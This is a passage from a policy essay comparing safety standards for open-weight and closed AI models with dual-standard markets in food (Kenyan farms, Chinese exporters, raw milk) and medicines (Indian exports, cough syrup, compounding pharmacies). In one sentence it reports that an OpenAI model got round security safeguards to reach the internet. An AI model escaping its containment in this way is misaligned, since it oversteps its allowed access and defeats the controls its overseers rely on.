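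He also disputed the letter's claims about safety. Its signatories argued that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years to produce. He wanted pre-release tests to settle such questions, and mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer.

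The charge of self-interest has some merit. A ban would have shielded Anthropic from competition, as Amodei admitted, and his other proposals would too, to some degree. Limits on chips and distillation would slow Chinese competitors, and mandatory tests would cost an open-weight developer money that it couldn't recover from people who download its models for free. But many of the letter's signatories also had a commercial interest. Meta publishes weights, Microsoft hosts other companies' models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's largest closed-model rivals, signed too, so not all established companies wanted to restrict free competitors. Whether the tests would work is also a separate question from Anthropic's motives, which were the subject of Sacks's accusation.

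Both sides wanted to keep most of the low-assurance tier, but they disagreed over what tests its most capable models should have to pass. Amodei's plan in effect sets a minimum standard based on a model's capability. But he conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would need the Chinese government's support. He thought China might support testing for biological weapons risks, since preventing such weapons is also in its interest.

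### Close rivals and careless ones

Kimi K3 was highly competitive, Chinese and open-weight, so reactions to it don't show which of these mattered most. Amodei separates them. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not it publishes the weights. He writes that the most dangerous model might be a secret one made for the Chinese military. Misuse of open-weight models is his secondary concern. When he argues against stopping AI development altogether, he is mainly worried about a powerful rival, and would be even if every Chinese model were well tested.

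American rivals can also put strong pressure on a developer to hurry, even if the low tier plays no part. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their security and alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling this delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Most of those companies publish safety frameworks of their own.

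Anthropic tightened its safety practices anyway. It stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. It was also moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will now wait 14 days before using it to help improve future models. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round security safeguards to reach the internet. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down would hurt them competitively, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's share price rose on the news of its pause.

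These delays came when open-weight models were closer than ever to being real substitutes. If Anthropic had made no progress for six weeks, an open-weight developer three months behind could have closed almost half the gap. Two careful developers slowed down despite these conditions, which is evidence against strong erosion. The evidence is fairly recent, though, and the delays are small compared with the pace of the work. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a year with six weeks lost would still contain about 92 weeks of progress at the old rate.

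## Food sold to two safety standards

OpenAI judged its open-weight gpt-oss models against the same danger threshold as its closed ones, so its safety practice reached both tiers. There are too few AI companies to tell whether that is typical, but food producers have sold to strict and lax markets side by side for decades. A farmer may grow beans for a British supermarket and cabbages for the nearest town. The strict standard spreads within the farm if the farmer takes the same care over both crops, and between producers if neighbours with no foreign customers start to take that care too. Most low-tier AI developers would improve only through the second kind of spread.

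### Kenyan farms with European customers

Many European supermarkets want their suppliers to meet GLOBALG.A.P., a private standard for farming practice. A certified farmer has to keep records, assess risks, learn to use pesticides safely and send irrigation water to an accredited laboratory for testing. More than 20,000 Kenyan farmers hold the certificate.

Gema, Keige and colleagues (2018), in *Catalysing food safety in the domestic horticulture sector in Kenya*, surveyed 218 fruit and vegetable farmers within three hours' drive of Nairobi. Of these, 78 were certified and 140 were uncertified but close by. Exports made up only 20–30% of what most households grew. Farmers answered separately for export crops and home crops, and the table shows the percentage who said they always followed each practice.

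| Practice | Certified, export crops | Certified, home crops | Uncertified, export crops | Uncertified, home crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | 74 | 57 | 32 | 26 |
| Assessing risks | 62 | 73 | 33 | 21 |
| Checking for pests and diseases | 78 | 90 | 44 | 36 |
| Getting training in production | 66 | 70 | 41 | 30 |
| Using clean harvesting equipment | 84 | 84 | 49 | 59 |

The certified farmers treated the crops they sold in Kenya much like their exports, although their Kenyan customers didn't ask them to. Only 4% said they never followed hygiene rules when harvesting crops for Kenyan customers, compared with 29% of the uncertified farmers. All the certified farmers said they almost always waited the required number of days between spraying a crop and picking it, which lets pesticide residues fall to a safe level. Among the uncertified farmers, 9% never waited before picking crops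 for Kenyan customers, because they didn't know about the rule.

The formula for keeping one standard helps explain this. Once a farmer has taken the training and built a pesticide store and a place to wash hands, using them for the cabbages costs almost nothing extra. Farmers also sell some beans in Kenya after exporters reject them for their looks, and these were treated the same way as the beans that went to Europe.

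Record keeping is the exception. It was 17 percentage points lower for home crops than for export crops, the largest drop in the table, probably because each record takes time and no Kenyan buyer wants to see it. So the part of the standard that provides assurance spread to home crops less than the parts that make food safer. With only 78 certified farmers, a difference of about ten points could be chance, and the higher figures for risk assessment and pest checks on home crops don't show that farmers were more careful with food for Kenyans.

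It is less clear that certification caused the good habits. Gema and colleagues chose farmers by judgement and referral, relied on the farmers' own accounts, and studied them only once. Well-organised farmers may be more likely to seek a certificate. The uncertified farmers also treated their two kinds of crop fairly alike, though to a lower standard, which suggests that most farmers have one routine for the whole farm, with or without certification. Following the same farms before and after certification would show whether the certificate improves that routine.

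Farmers' health provides some evidence that the change is real. *Agrifood supply chain, private-sector standards, and farmers' health* (Asfaw, Mithöfer and Waibel, 2010) found that Kenyan farmers who adopted export standards had 70% fewer acute illnesses than similar farmers who had not, and spent 50–60% less on treating them. Certified farmers seem to choose less toxic pesticides, but the evidence is mixed on whether they use less in total. None of this evidence measures residues on the vegetables Kenyans eat.

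### Neighbours and brokers

The uncertified farmers lived near certified ones but followed the practices much less often. On home crops, 46% of them never consulted the government's list of approved pesticides, while 79% of certified farmers always did. The uncertified farmers may have learned something from their neighbours, but not enough to close the gap. Gema and colleagues couldn't check for this effect because they had no group of distant farmers for comparison.

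Knowledge spread mostly through contracts with exporters. An exporter trains the farmers whose beans it plans to sell in Europe and has no reason to train their neighbours. Of the certified farmers who had received training, 64% named exporters' agronomists as their main source, and the exporters paid for most of the visits. The figure was 23% for uncertified farmers, many of whom also grew some export crops. Only 13% of the uncertified had learned mainly from other farmers.

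Once food left the certified farms, buyers also couldn't tell that it had been grown more safely. Certified farmers sold 70% of their home produce through brokers, who mixed it with everyone else's. Most of it then went to open-air markets, where 98% of traders were unaware of food safety as an issue and some sprinkled vegetables with dirty water to keep them fresh. A cabbage grown to European standards could be contaminated by the time someone bought it, and even a clean one looked the same as the rest and sold for the same price.

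Some shoppers in Nairobi tried to avoid the problem by going to grocery stores that described their vegetables as "natural" or "organic", much as Szasz's Americans bought bottled water. But the stores got 72% of their supplies directly from the same open-air markets, and no public body tested produce routinely. Although safer food existed, the people willing to pay for it had no way to find it.

### China asks exporters to sell at home

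Chinese food exporters had a reputation for quality long before most of them sold much in China. Insurance Journal (2007) described a fish processor in Shandong province that packed salmon for Americans and cod for McDonald's in Japan, and whose fish had been tested for more than 100 banned chemicals. The Chinese government was already presenting such companies as models for the rest of the industry. In early 2016, it started a campaign to get exporters to offer the same food to Chinese shoppers.

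The programme's name translates as "same line, same standard, same quality". According to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Notice on Promoting "Same Line, Same Standard, Same Quality"* (2021), a product qualifies if a company makes it to the same standards for sale in China and in a particular foreign market. Joining is voluntary. The company can hire an outside body to evaluate the product or declare for itself that the product complies.

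By July 2017 more than 1,500 companies had joined, according to Newsgd's *Quality exported food turns to home market*. That was about 8% of China's nearly 20,000 certified food exporters. Chinese buyers ordered about $1.5 billion of the products in 2016, compared with annual food exports of more than $50 billion.

For some exporters the change was easy. A manager at Shandong Lufeng, which makes more than 1,000 kinds of frozen and cooked food, said the company used the same factories and standards for Chinese and foreign customers (Zhao, Wang and Wang, *Meat, vegetable quality appeals to domestic market*, 2017). Others had trouble getting shoppers to pay more. Newsgd reported that Longnan Changcheng, a juice maker in Gansu province, sold its additive-free apple juice for about 50% more than many similar products. Its production costs were higher than its Chinese competitors', and few shoppers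 knew the brand.

The low number of participants suggests that strict export standards don't spread to the home market simply because a factory could serve both markets. An exporter that sells nothing at home has no domestic version to replace with the export one. To start selling there, it has to find shops, advertise and win customers from cheaper rivals. Trade researcher Zhou Mi, quoted by the Hangzhou government (2025), called building supply chains and consumer trust from scratch "costly and complex".

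But the number of participants is a poor measure of the programme's effect, because an exporter could sell identical food in China without joining. Longnan Changcheng entered the Chinese market around 2015, before the campaign began, and its manager gave weak foreign demand as the reason. Some spread would therefore have happened anyway, mostly when exports were doing badly. There is also no sign yet that companies with only Chinese customers raised their standards to compete, which the government hoped would happen in the long run.

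China has since made joining easier. In November 2025 the regulator announced that companies could assess their own products, as GMT8 Press' *State Administration for Market Regulation* (2025) reported. The State Administration for Market Regulation's 2025 draft of that announcement excluded special foods because they affect the health of infants, elderly people and other vulnerable groups. So the regulator was willing to accept a company's own assessment of biscuits but not of infant formula, the product at the centre of the 2008 melamine scandal.

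A further draft from September 2026 would create a single official mark for products in the programme, according to LexisNexis China's *SAMR to Advance "Same Production Lines, Same Standards and Same Quality"* (2026). Zhitongcaijing's *The General Administration of Market Regulation publicly solicited opinions* (2026) adds that shoppers could scan a code to see which standard the product meets. Companies would have to file basic details with the provincial regulator but could choose whether to show inspection reports. The mark would let shoppers tell the juice maker's products from everyone else's, but without the reports it offers about as much assurance as an AI company's unaudited safety framework.

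### Raw milk as a legal low tier

Pasteurisation heats milk enough to kill dangerous bacteria. Since 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration has required it for milk sold across state lines, but each state decides whether farmers may sell raw milk within its borders. In May 2019, 27 states allowed raw milk sales, 14 in shops and 13 only on the farm. The other 23 states and the District of Columbia prohibited them, though some let people buy a share in a cow and drink its milk.

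*Foodborne illness outbreaks linked to unpasteurised milk* (Koski, Kisselburgh and colleagues, 2022) compared outbreaks from 2013 to 2018 by legal status. An outbreak here means at least two people with a similar illness from the same food.

| Law on selling raw milk | Jurisdictions | Outbreaks within one state | Outbreaks per jurisdiction over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale allowed | 27 | 58 | 2.1 |
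| Sale prohibited | 24 | 16 | 0.7 |

States that allowed sales had 3.2 times as many outbreaks as states that banned them, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 7.6. Among the states that allowed sales, those that permitted them in shops had 3.6 times as many outbreaks as those that limited them to farms. The earlier *Increased Outbreaks Associated with Nonpasteurized Milk, United States, 2007–2012* (Mungai, Behravesh and Gould, 2015) also links outbreaks to legal sales. Outbreaks rose from 30 in the first three years studied to 51 in the next three, and 81% involved milk bought in a state where selling it was legal.

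These figures don't show that raw milk is more dangerous per glass where it is legal, because more people probably drink it there and Koski and colleagues couldn't adjust for that. *Recent Trends in Unpasteurized Fluid Milk Outbreaks, Legalization, and Consumption* (Whitehead and Lake, 2018) tries to adjust for it by estimating consumption from licensing records. It reports that outbreaks relative to the amount of raw milk consumed had fallen by 74% since 2005, even as more states allowed sales. The size of the drop is uncertain because licensing records probably miss milk from cow shares and illegal sales. Some of the drop could come from better hygiene on raw-milk farms. That might count as spread if the farmers borrowed their methods from ordinary dairies, but the paper only recommends studying such safety programmes.

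Both findings can be true, since legal sale can bring in many new drinkers while each glass becomes safer. Total harm depends on the number of drinkers and the risk per glass. Some of it falls on people who didn't choose the risk, since 48% of those who became ill in the 2013–2018 outbreaks were under 20.

Safety standards for pasteurised milk show no sign of having fallen. Nine of the ten states that changed their raw milk laws between 2012 and May 2019 made raw milk easier to get, but the federal pasteurisation rule remained in force. From 1998 to 2018, health departments linked nine outbreaks to pasteurised milk and 202 to raw milk, although far more people drink pasteurised milk. Nine outbreaks in 21 years are too few to reveal a small decline in dairies' care, and nobody seems to have looked for one directly. The outbreaks from pasteurised milk were also much larger, averaging 237 illnesses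 compared with 13, partly because of one very large outbreak in California and because a failure in the high tier can reach many more customers.

Raw milk is a case of separation, but a weak test of it. Only 1–2% of American adults drink raw milk in a given week, and it usually costs more than pasteurised milk, so a large dairy loses few sales to it. Pasteurising less carefully wouldn't win those customers, because they want unpasteurised milk, and shipping the less carefully pasteurised milk to another state would break federal law. In contrast, open-weight AI models take customers from closed ones by being cheaper, and no comparable law sets a minimum for most of the high tier's practices.

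### The same brand with a different recipe

In 2017 Slovakia's agriculture ministry complained that food companies were selling inferior versions of their products in eastern Europe. Other countries in the region made similar complaints. The European Commission asked its science service, the Joint Research Centre, to compare branded foods across the EU using a single method.

The results came out in June 2019 and covered 1,380 samples of 128 products from 19 countries. According to the documentation centre CDE Almería, 9% of the products had identical front packaging but a different composition in different countries. RTVS's *Study shows no evidence of "East vs West" food discrimination* reported that another 22% had similar packaging but a different composition. In a further 27%, both the composition and the packaging differed, which gave shoppers some warning.

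The differences didn't follow an east–west line. Vladimír Šucha, who led the Joint Research Centre, said the study had not confirmed that companies discriminated against newer member states. That weakens the original complaint but doesn't disprove every case of it. The sample didn't represent all the food sold in the EU, and the University of Reading noted that the comparison used ingredient labels and the fronts of packages. Such a comparison could show that two versions of a biscuit had different amounts of butter, but not which one people would prefer.

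The dispute was mainly about composition. Every version had to meet the same EU safety rules, so a company that wanted to save money in one country could change the recipe but couldn't sell unsafe food. The shared rules had removed the low tier for safety and left companies free to vary everything above the minimum.

The EU responded by regulating what companies tell shoppers. An amendment to its law on unfair commercial practices has applied since 28 May 2022, according to the European Commission. The amendment bars companies from marketing a product as identical to one sold in another member state if the composition or characteristics differ significantly. It still allows differences for legitimate and objective reasons, according to EUbusiness, such as national laws, the supply of ingredients or efforts to make food healthier. A company without such a reason can comply by changing the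 packaging. The law therefore makes it harder to hide a second version, but doesn't require companies to use the same recipe everywhere.

### What AI models share with certified farms

Safe practice spread most easily where one producer served both markets with the same workers and facilities. OpenAI, Amazon and Meta are in that position because they can use the same staff and tests for their open-weight and closed models. The Kenyan results suggest that these companies' open-weight models will get much of the care that their closed models do, but with less thorough paperwork. Moonshot and Z.ai are more like the uncertified neighbours. They can read what the careful developers publish, but being near good practice did little for the Kenyan farmers who had no contract.

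The exporters' agronomists have no real equivalent in AI. The government testers who examined Z.ai's models report what they find, but they don't train Z.ai's staff or return regularly. Hosting companies come closest, because a large host could require a model to pass its own safety tests before listing it, and could show the developer how to pass them.

People can check an AI model against its label in a way they can't check vegetables. A developer or tester can publish a hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of a file, and anyone who downloads the weights can confirm that their copy matches the one that was tested. But even a harmless change to the weights, such as compressing a model to run on a smaller computer, produces a different code. A company that builds a modified model into its own product under a new name is in the same position as the Nairobi broker, and its customers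 can't tell what testing the original had. Customers who use a model through a host don't have the file, so they have to trust the host about which version they are using.

Closed models raise the problem the EU found with branded food, because a chatbot can have weaker filters in Kenya than in Europe under the same name. A rule like the EU's would let a company keep both versions as long as it told customers which one they had. A hospital in Nairobi could then ask for the European version, though disclosure alone wouldn't make the Kenyan one safer.

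## Medicines made to two quality standards

Kenyan farmers with European customers mostly used one routine for all their crops, but a drug factory can easily use several. It makes medicines in batches, and each batch has its own ingredients, tests and packaging. A manager can use the same equipment to make a cheap version for one country and the best version for another. Patients can't see the difference, and in many countries the regulator can't either.

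### Three grades from one factory

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) inspects factories before it buys drugs for its programmes. *Substandard medicines in resource-poor settings* (Caudron, Ford and colleagues, 2008) describes its pharmacists' visits to 180 sites over four years. Manufacturers that regularly passed the strictest inspections adjusted their standards to the country receiving the drugs. Some made a high grade for strictly regulated markets and demanding buyers such as UN agencies, an intermediate grade for middle-income countries, and a much lower grade for countries with weak regulation.

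The active ingredient can account for more than 80% of a finished drug's price. At 80%, a company that puts in only three-quarters of the stated dose saves a fifth of the price. It can also save by sterilising injections for less time or using packaging that lets in moisture. The factory can make these changes batch by batch, so keeping two versions costs very little. The one-standard formula predicts that a company will split its product under these conditions.

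The visits are good evidence that the practice exists, but they don't show how common it is. MSF chose the sites, and Caudron and colleagues don't say how many of the 180 made several grades. They also blame rich countries for tolerating the practice. A 1997 analysis found loose controls on drugs that Europe exported to developing countries. The EU extended its manufacturing rules to exports in 2003, but five years later exported drugs were still evaluated much less rigorously than those for European patients. Exporting governments expected the importing country to check the drugs, although the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that only one country in six had a fully functional drug regulator.

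### What inspectors check

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is a set of rules for running a drug factory. Inspectors check whether the company tests its raw materials, keeps equipment and air clean, trains its staff, records every step of each batch, and can trace and recall faulty batches. A GMP certificate describes the factory at the time of the visit and doesn't guarantee that the company follows the same procedures for every customer.

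Under its prequalification programme, which began in 2001, the WHO evaluates a particular product and inspects the factory that makes it. Assessors review the manufacturer's evidence on the quality of the ingredients, how long the drug lasts in heat and humidity, and whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. The WHO later tests samples from the market. Large donors such as the Global Fund prefer prequalified products, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to apply.

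The programme became influential enough that in 2005 four African countries refused to register an HIV drug combination that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared, because the WHO hadn't prequalified it. But in 2008 it covered only drugs for HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, reproductive health and avian flu, which left out most essential drugs.

Strict buyers can also find few or no acceptable suppliers. When MSF and UNICEF assessed 11 factories that made injectable penicillin, only two met the WHO's manufacturing rules. Drugs from the other nine were routinely on sale in Asia and Africa. If MSF urgently needs a drug and can find no good source, its medical directors weigh the risks and may temporarily approve an unproven one.

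### The same company's pills in different countries

The best way to test whether a drug's quality depends on its destination is to buy one company's drug in several places. In *Poor-Quality Drugs and Global Trade*, Bate, Jin and colleagues (2016; working paper 2014) did this with 1,470 samples of antibiotics and tuberculosis drugs labelled as coming from India. Shoppers posing as ordinary customers bought them from pharmacies in India, in African countries and in five middle-income countries elsewhere. The researchers then ran a basic test of how much of the correct active ingredient each sample contained.

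In total, 10.9% of the samples failed. Most of the failures, 7% of all samples, contained too little of the right ingredient, and the other 4% or so contained none. Bate and colleagues treat underdosed drugs as substandard rather than fake, because a criminal who fakes a drug has little reason to pay for the real ingredient. Underdosed drugs were more common among unregistered products in Africa (those the local regulator had not approved for sale) than among drugs sold in India or the middle-income countries.

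Bate and colleagues compared the same drug from the same manufacturer across destinations and still found lower quality in Africa, so buying from worse manufacturers does not fully explain the gap. They concluded that Indian companies, or the traders who export for them, probably vary quality by destination.

Bad storage is a less convincing explanation, since heat in an African pharmacy should damage registered and unregistered drugs alike, though it can't be excluded because unregistered drugs may pass through worse warehouses. Some counterfeiters may also use a little of the real ingredient and print a well-known company's name on the box. But one survey in Laos that Caudron and colleagues cite suggests that counterfeiting isn't the main problem, since 18 of 19 poor-quality medicines came from their stated manufacturers.

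The link with registration matters for AI because registration is a form of assurance. If unchecked drugs were the most likely to be weak, a missing check was a useful warning to buyers, though it didn't prove that a particular pill was bad.

### Cancer drugs in four African countries

More recent evidence concerns cancer drugs, which researchers had seldom surveyed because they are dangerous to handle. A team led from the University of Notre Dame collected 251 samples from 12 hospitals and 25 pharmacies in Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya and Malawi in 2023 and early 2024. Wampler's *In sub-Saharan Africa, 1 in 6 cancer medications found to be defective* gives 90–110% of the stated dose as the acceptable range for most products, but the samples ranged from 28% to 120%. Of 191 distinct batches, 32 failed.

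Medical Brief's *Africa bears brunt of substandard cancer drugs with 20% fail rate* reprints the abstract, which includes a check on storage. Expired drugs failed 17% of the time and drugs still in date failed 20%, so age doesn't seem to explain the failures. Visual inspection of products and packaging, the region's main method of detection, identified three of the 32 bad batches.

The survey didn't test the same brands in rich countries, so it shows how bad the low tier is but not whether companies made a better version for other markets. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that 16 of the 17 companies whose drugs failed were Indian, and that the drugs had gone to more than 100 countries, including the United States and Britain. All eight samples of one drug from Venus Remedies failed, and six contained less than half the stated dose. The company called the results "not scientifically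 plausible", said its own tests of those batches had given good results, and suggested that poor storage might be responsible. Medical Brief objects that poor storage should have damaged other companies' drugs too.

Shereen Nabhani-Gebara of the British Oncology Pharmacists Association wanted Britain's regulator to examine the manufacturers' paperwork closely, and suggested it might need to re-check or even repeat some of their studies (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, December 2025). Nepal, one of the biggest importers of the failed brands, can't test cancer drugs at all.

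### Do a firm's other products improve?

If strict inspection changes a company's habits, its uninspected drugs should improve too, but good evidence exists only for the inspected ones. In a WHO survey of malaria drugs in six African countries, published in 2011, more than a quarter of the samples failed quality tests, compared with fewer than 4% of those prequalified by WHO. But better companies may be more likely to apply for prequalification, and the survey provides little information about the other drugs those companies sold.

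*Relationship between Prices and Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Manufacturers*, published in 2024, allows a rough check. It lists results for the 11 most common manufacturers of generic drugs sold in Cameroon, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo without approval from a strict regulator. Two of the names listed, Strides Arcolab and Strides Shasun, belonged at different times to the same Indian company, which also had American-approved factories and prequalified HIV drugs.

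| | Samples | Failed | Failed by an extreme margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strides, under both names | 28 | 4 (14%) | 0 |
| The other nine manufacturers | 140 | 21 (15%) | 10 (7%) |

Strides' less closely checked drugs failed about as often as other companies' drugs, but none of its 28 samples failed badly. The company may have learned to avoid serious errors from strict inspection elsewhere. It could also be luck, since a company with an average rate of extreme failures would have about a one in eight chance of having none in 28 samples. Some of the other nine companies may have had strict foreign customers too. A proper test would sample a company's other drugs before and after its first prequalification, but no such study seems to exist.

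Even medicines subject to foreign inspection don't always meet the required standard. The Indian company Ranbaxy sold generics in the United States for years with FDA approval. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs from two Indian factories and making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million.

### A syrup test for exports only

India made a safety check for cough syrups compulsory for exports first. Many syrups need a solvent such as propylene glycol. Diethylene glycol, a cheap liquid found in brake fluid, looks much the same, and manufacturers sometimes use it instead, by mistake or to save money. It destroys the kidneys, and it killed about 100 Americans in 1937 and more than 30 Indian children in 1998.

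In 2022, 70 children in Gambia and 19 in Uzbekistan died in cases linked to cough syrup from India, according to Free Malaysia Today's *India makes tests mandatory for cough syrup export* (2023). WHO tests found diethylene glycol in the Gambian syrups, which Maiden Pharmaceuticals had supplied. India disputed the link to the Gambian deaths. Its own tests found no toxins in Maiden's drugs but did find contaminants in many from Marion Biotech, whose syrups had gone to Uzbekistan, according to Hit 96.7's *India makes tests mandatory for cough syrup export after overseas deaths*.

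The trade ministry responded with the Directorate General of Foreign Trade's *Amendment in Export Policy of Cough Syrup* (2023). From 1 June 2023, a company could export cough syrup only if an approved laboratory had tested a sample and issued a certificate. The order applied only to exports. After Indian manufacturers asked for relief, the government relaxed the requirement in October 2024 for syrup going to the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and several other strict markets, according to Taxscan. The full requirement then applied mainly to exports to countries with weaker regulators, whereas usually the strictest markets get the most checking.

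India didn't require an equivalent test for syrup sold domestically. Indian law already required drugmakers to test every batch of raw materials and finished medicine, but they did this testing themselves, and some skipped it. In 2025, syrup could therefore be sold in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh on its manufacturer's word, without the outside laboratory certificate required for export to Gambia.

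At least 24 children died that autumn after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup made by the Indian company Sresan Pharma, according to Dawn's *WHO says India has much to do on toxic cough syrup* (2025). The syrup contained nearly 500 times the permitted amount of the toxin diethylene glycol. The WHO called the lack of a domestic testing rule a "regulatory gap". Regulators found the toxin in two more brands and told the WHO that none of the three had been exported, as The South First's *WHO sounds alarm on toxic Indian cough syrups* reports.

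The export rule failed to spread partly because it tested single shipments after production, so a company could pass without changing how it bought solvents or ran its factory. Kenyan farmers, by contrast, got training and equipment that also helped with the crops they sold at home. And if Coldrif was never exported, the test gave Sresan no reason to change anything. An AI developer with no customers in a strict market would be in a similar position.

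### The rules that followed

India had also tried to raise standards in every factory. After the deaths abroad, it revised Schedule M, its manufacturing code, to bring it closer to the WHO's rules, and published the new version in January 2024. Of these events, this is the best candidate for a norm spreading, because an international standard became the legal minimum for medicines sold in India. But small and medium-sized companies, which make most of the generics for India and for weakly regulated countries, got more time. Abrol, John and Singh (2026) report in *The quality challenge for generic medicines in India* that the government repeatedly extended these companies' deadline, so the code came last to the companies that most needed it. In October 2025 officials were planning to drop the export test once factories had upgraded.

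Most of the stricter domestic rules came after the deaths in Madhya Pradesh. Inspections that autumn found that several licensed drugmakers weren't testing each batch of ingredients, according to Business Standard's *CDSCO mandates digital batch-wise clearance for high-risk pharma solvents* (2026). The national regulator told solvent makers to get a licence through a government website and upload details of each batch. A year later it barred factories from releasing any batch of ten high-risk ingredients, including propylene glycol and glycerine, without clearance from the online system. In June 2026 the government also stopped shops without a full retail licence from selling cough syrup in villages of fewer than 1,000 people (Singh, *Govt tightens sale of cough syrups*, 2026).

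Three proposals from November 2026 would change the rules again. The first would require qualified staff to approve each batch of medicine before release (Business Standard, *Centre proposes mandatory qualified personnel for drug batch release*, 2026). The second would suspend a company's manufacturing licence as soon as one of its drugs failed a critical test (Business Standard, *Govt proposes immediate licence suspension for substandard drugmakers*, 2026). The third would tighten rules on distribution but loosen the new manufacturing code for certain kinds of drug (IANS, *Govt proposes pharma distribution norms, eases revised Schedule M rules*, 2026).

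These rules responded to deaths at home, so the export market's example played little part in raising the minimum standard. The rules may also prove weaker than they look. In late October 2026 the regulator was still asking state officials to make drugmakers test their raw materials, a year after its first request and long after the law had required it. Nagarajan similarly argues in *DEG deaths* (2025) that the deaths exposed gaps in regulation from the factory to the pharmacist, despite earlier announcements of higher standards and regular inspections. The clearance system for solvents is more promising because it doesn't leave everything to the drugmaker, although it depends on suppliers uploading honest data.

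### Compounding pharmacies

The United States has one of the world's strictest drug markets, but it allows a tier of medicines made to a lower standard. Compounding pharmacies mix these medicines to order, such as a liquid version of a tablet for a child who can't swallow pills. The FDA doesn't review them before sale, and the pharmacies don't have to follow GMP. The exemption makes sense for a pharmacist who serves one patient at a time.

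The New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts used the exemption to make drugs on the scale of a manufacturer. In 2012 it sent more than 17,000 vials of a steroid injection, from three contaminated batches, to clinics in 23 states. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 people who developed meningitis or other infections from fungus in the vials, 64 of whom died.

A law that Congress passed in November 2013 created a middle tier of "outsourcing facilities".

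| | Approved manufacturer | Outsourcing facility | Compounding pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews the medicine before sale | Yes | No | No |
| Must follow GMP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main inspector | FDA | FDA | State pharmacy board |
| Must report serious side effects to the FDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can supply hospitals without a prescription for each patient | Yes | Yes | No |

Joining the middle tier is voluntary. A pharmacy that registers accepts FDA inspections and gets the right to sell in bulk to hospitals, so it has a commercial reason to provide more assurance. But only about 90 facilities had registered by 2025, while thousands of pharmacies still compounded under the lighter rules.

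Weight-loss drugs then made the low tier much larger. Pharmacies normally can't sell copies of an approved drug, but they can during a shortage. In 2022 the FDA declared shortages of semaglutide, the ingredient in Novo Nordisk's Wegovy, and tirzepatide, the ingredient in Eli Lilly's Zepbound. Online clinics began selling compounded versions, often for less than $300 a month when Wegovy's list price was about $1,350. The shortages had ended by February 2025, and pharmacies had to stop making plain copies within months. Many kept making versions with unusual doses or added vitamins, which they argued were personalised medicines. That summer, Novo Nordisk estimated that about a million Americans were using compounded versions.

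By the end of July 2025, the FDA had received 605 reports of harm linked to compounded semaglutide and 545 linked to compounded tirzepatide. Some patients had measured the wrong dose from a vial. These reports don't prove that the drugs caused the harm, and most compounding pharmacies don't have to file them, so the counts are a poor measure of the total harm.

Compounded drugs are a stronger test of erosion than raw milk, because they took customers from approved drugs by being cheaper, as open-weight AI models do with the high tier. Novo Nordisk blamed compounded copies when it lowered its sales forecast in July 2025. It responded by cutting its price, selling Wegovy directly to patients for $499 a month from March 2025 and $349 from November. Competition from Eli Lilly and pressure from the White House also helped bring prices down. Novo Nordisk could not legally have responded by dropping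 GMP, because the law still required it for approved drugs.

### A batch has a specification

Any competent laboratory can buy a sample of a drug and test it without having to trust the manufacturer, because published standards set how much of the active ingredient a pill should contain and limit how much diethylene glycol a syrup may contain. Researchers in Indiana used such a test to fail a drug that its manufacturer defended. No comparable standard limits how much help an AI model may give with a cyberattack, so two testers may choose different tasks, spend different amounts of effort on getting round the model's refusals, and disagree about what counts as a failure.

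Even for drugs, testing samples doesn't find every danger. Suppose 1% of the vials in a batch contain fungus and a laboratory tests 20 of them. The chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99^20, or 82%, so the batch will probably pass. For this reason, regulators rely on good manufacturing practice (GMP) and check the air filters, sterilising equipment and records as well as the vials.

Rare failures in an AI model are similarly hard to find by testing, which is one argument for auditing how a developer works. But drug inspectors know what to look for because manufacturers have long known how long to heat a vial, and at what temperature, to kill fungus in it. AI auditors can confirm that a developer followed its own procedures, but nobody has yet established which procedures reliably produce a safe model.

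## Where incidents would surface first

In the African survey of cancer drugs, visual inspection identified only three of the 32 bad batches. Without laboratory tests, hardly anyone would have known about the rest. Harm from AI models can also go unnoticed, so the tier with more known incidents may be the less harmful one. Forecasting where an AI incident will come to light requires separate estimates of how much harm each tier does and how much of that harm people notice and report.

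### From harm to report

The number of incidents on record is a product of four quantities:

Reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share noticed × share reported

The figures below are illustrative and cover one year.

| | Low tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|
| Units of use | 20 | 80 |
| Harms per unit | 5 | 1 |
| Total harms | 100 | 80 |
| Share noticed | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those reported | 20% | 80% |
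| Reported incidents | 2 | 32 |

The low tier causes 56% of the harm but accounts for 6% of the reports. Dividing each tier's reports by its use would make the high tier look four times as dangerous as the low tier, when it is actually a fifth as dangerous.

Given these numbers, if harms happen at random through the year, the high tier's first report comes after about 11 days on average and the low tier's after about six months. The chance that the high tier's comes first is 32/34, or 94%.

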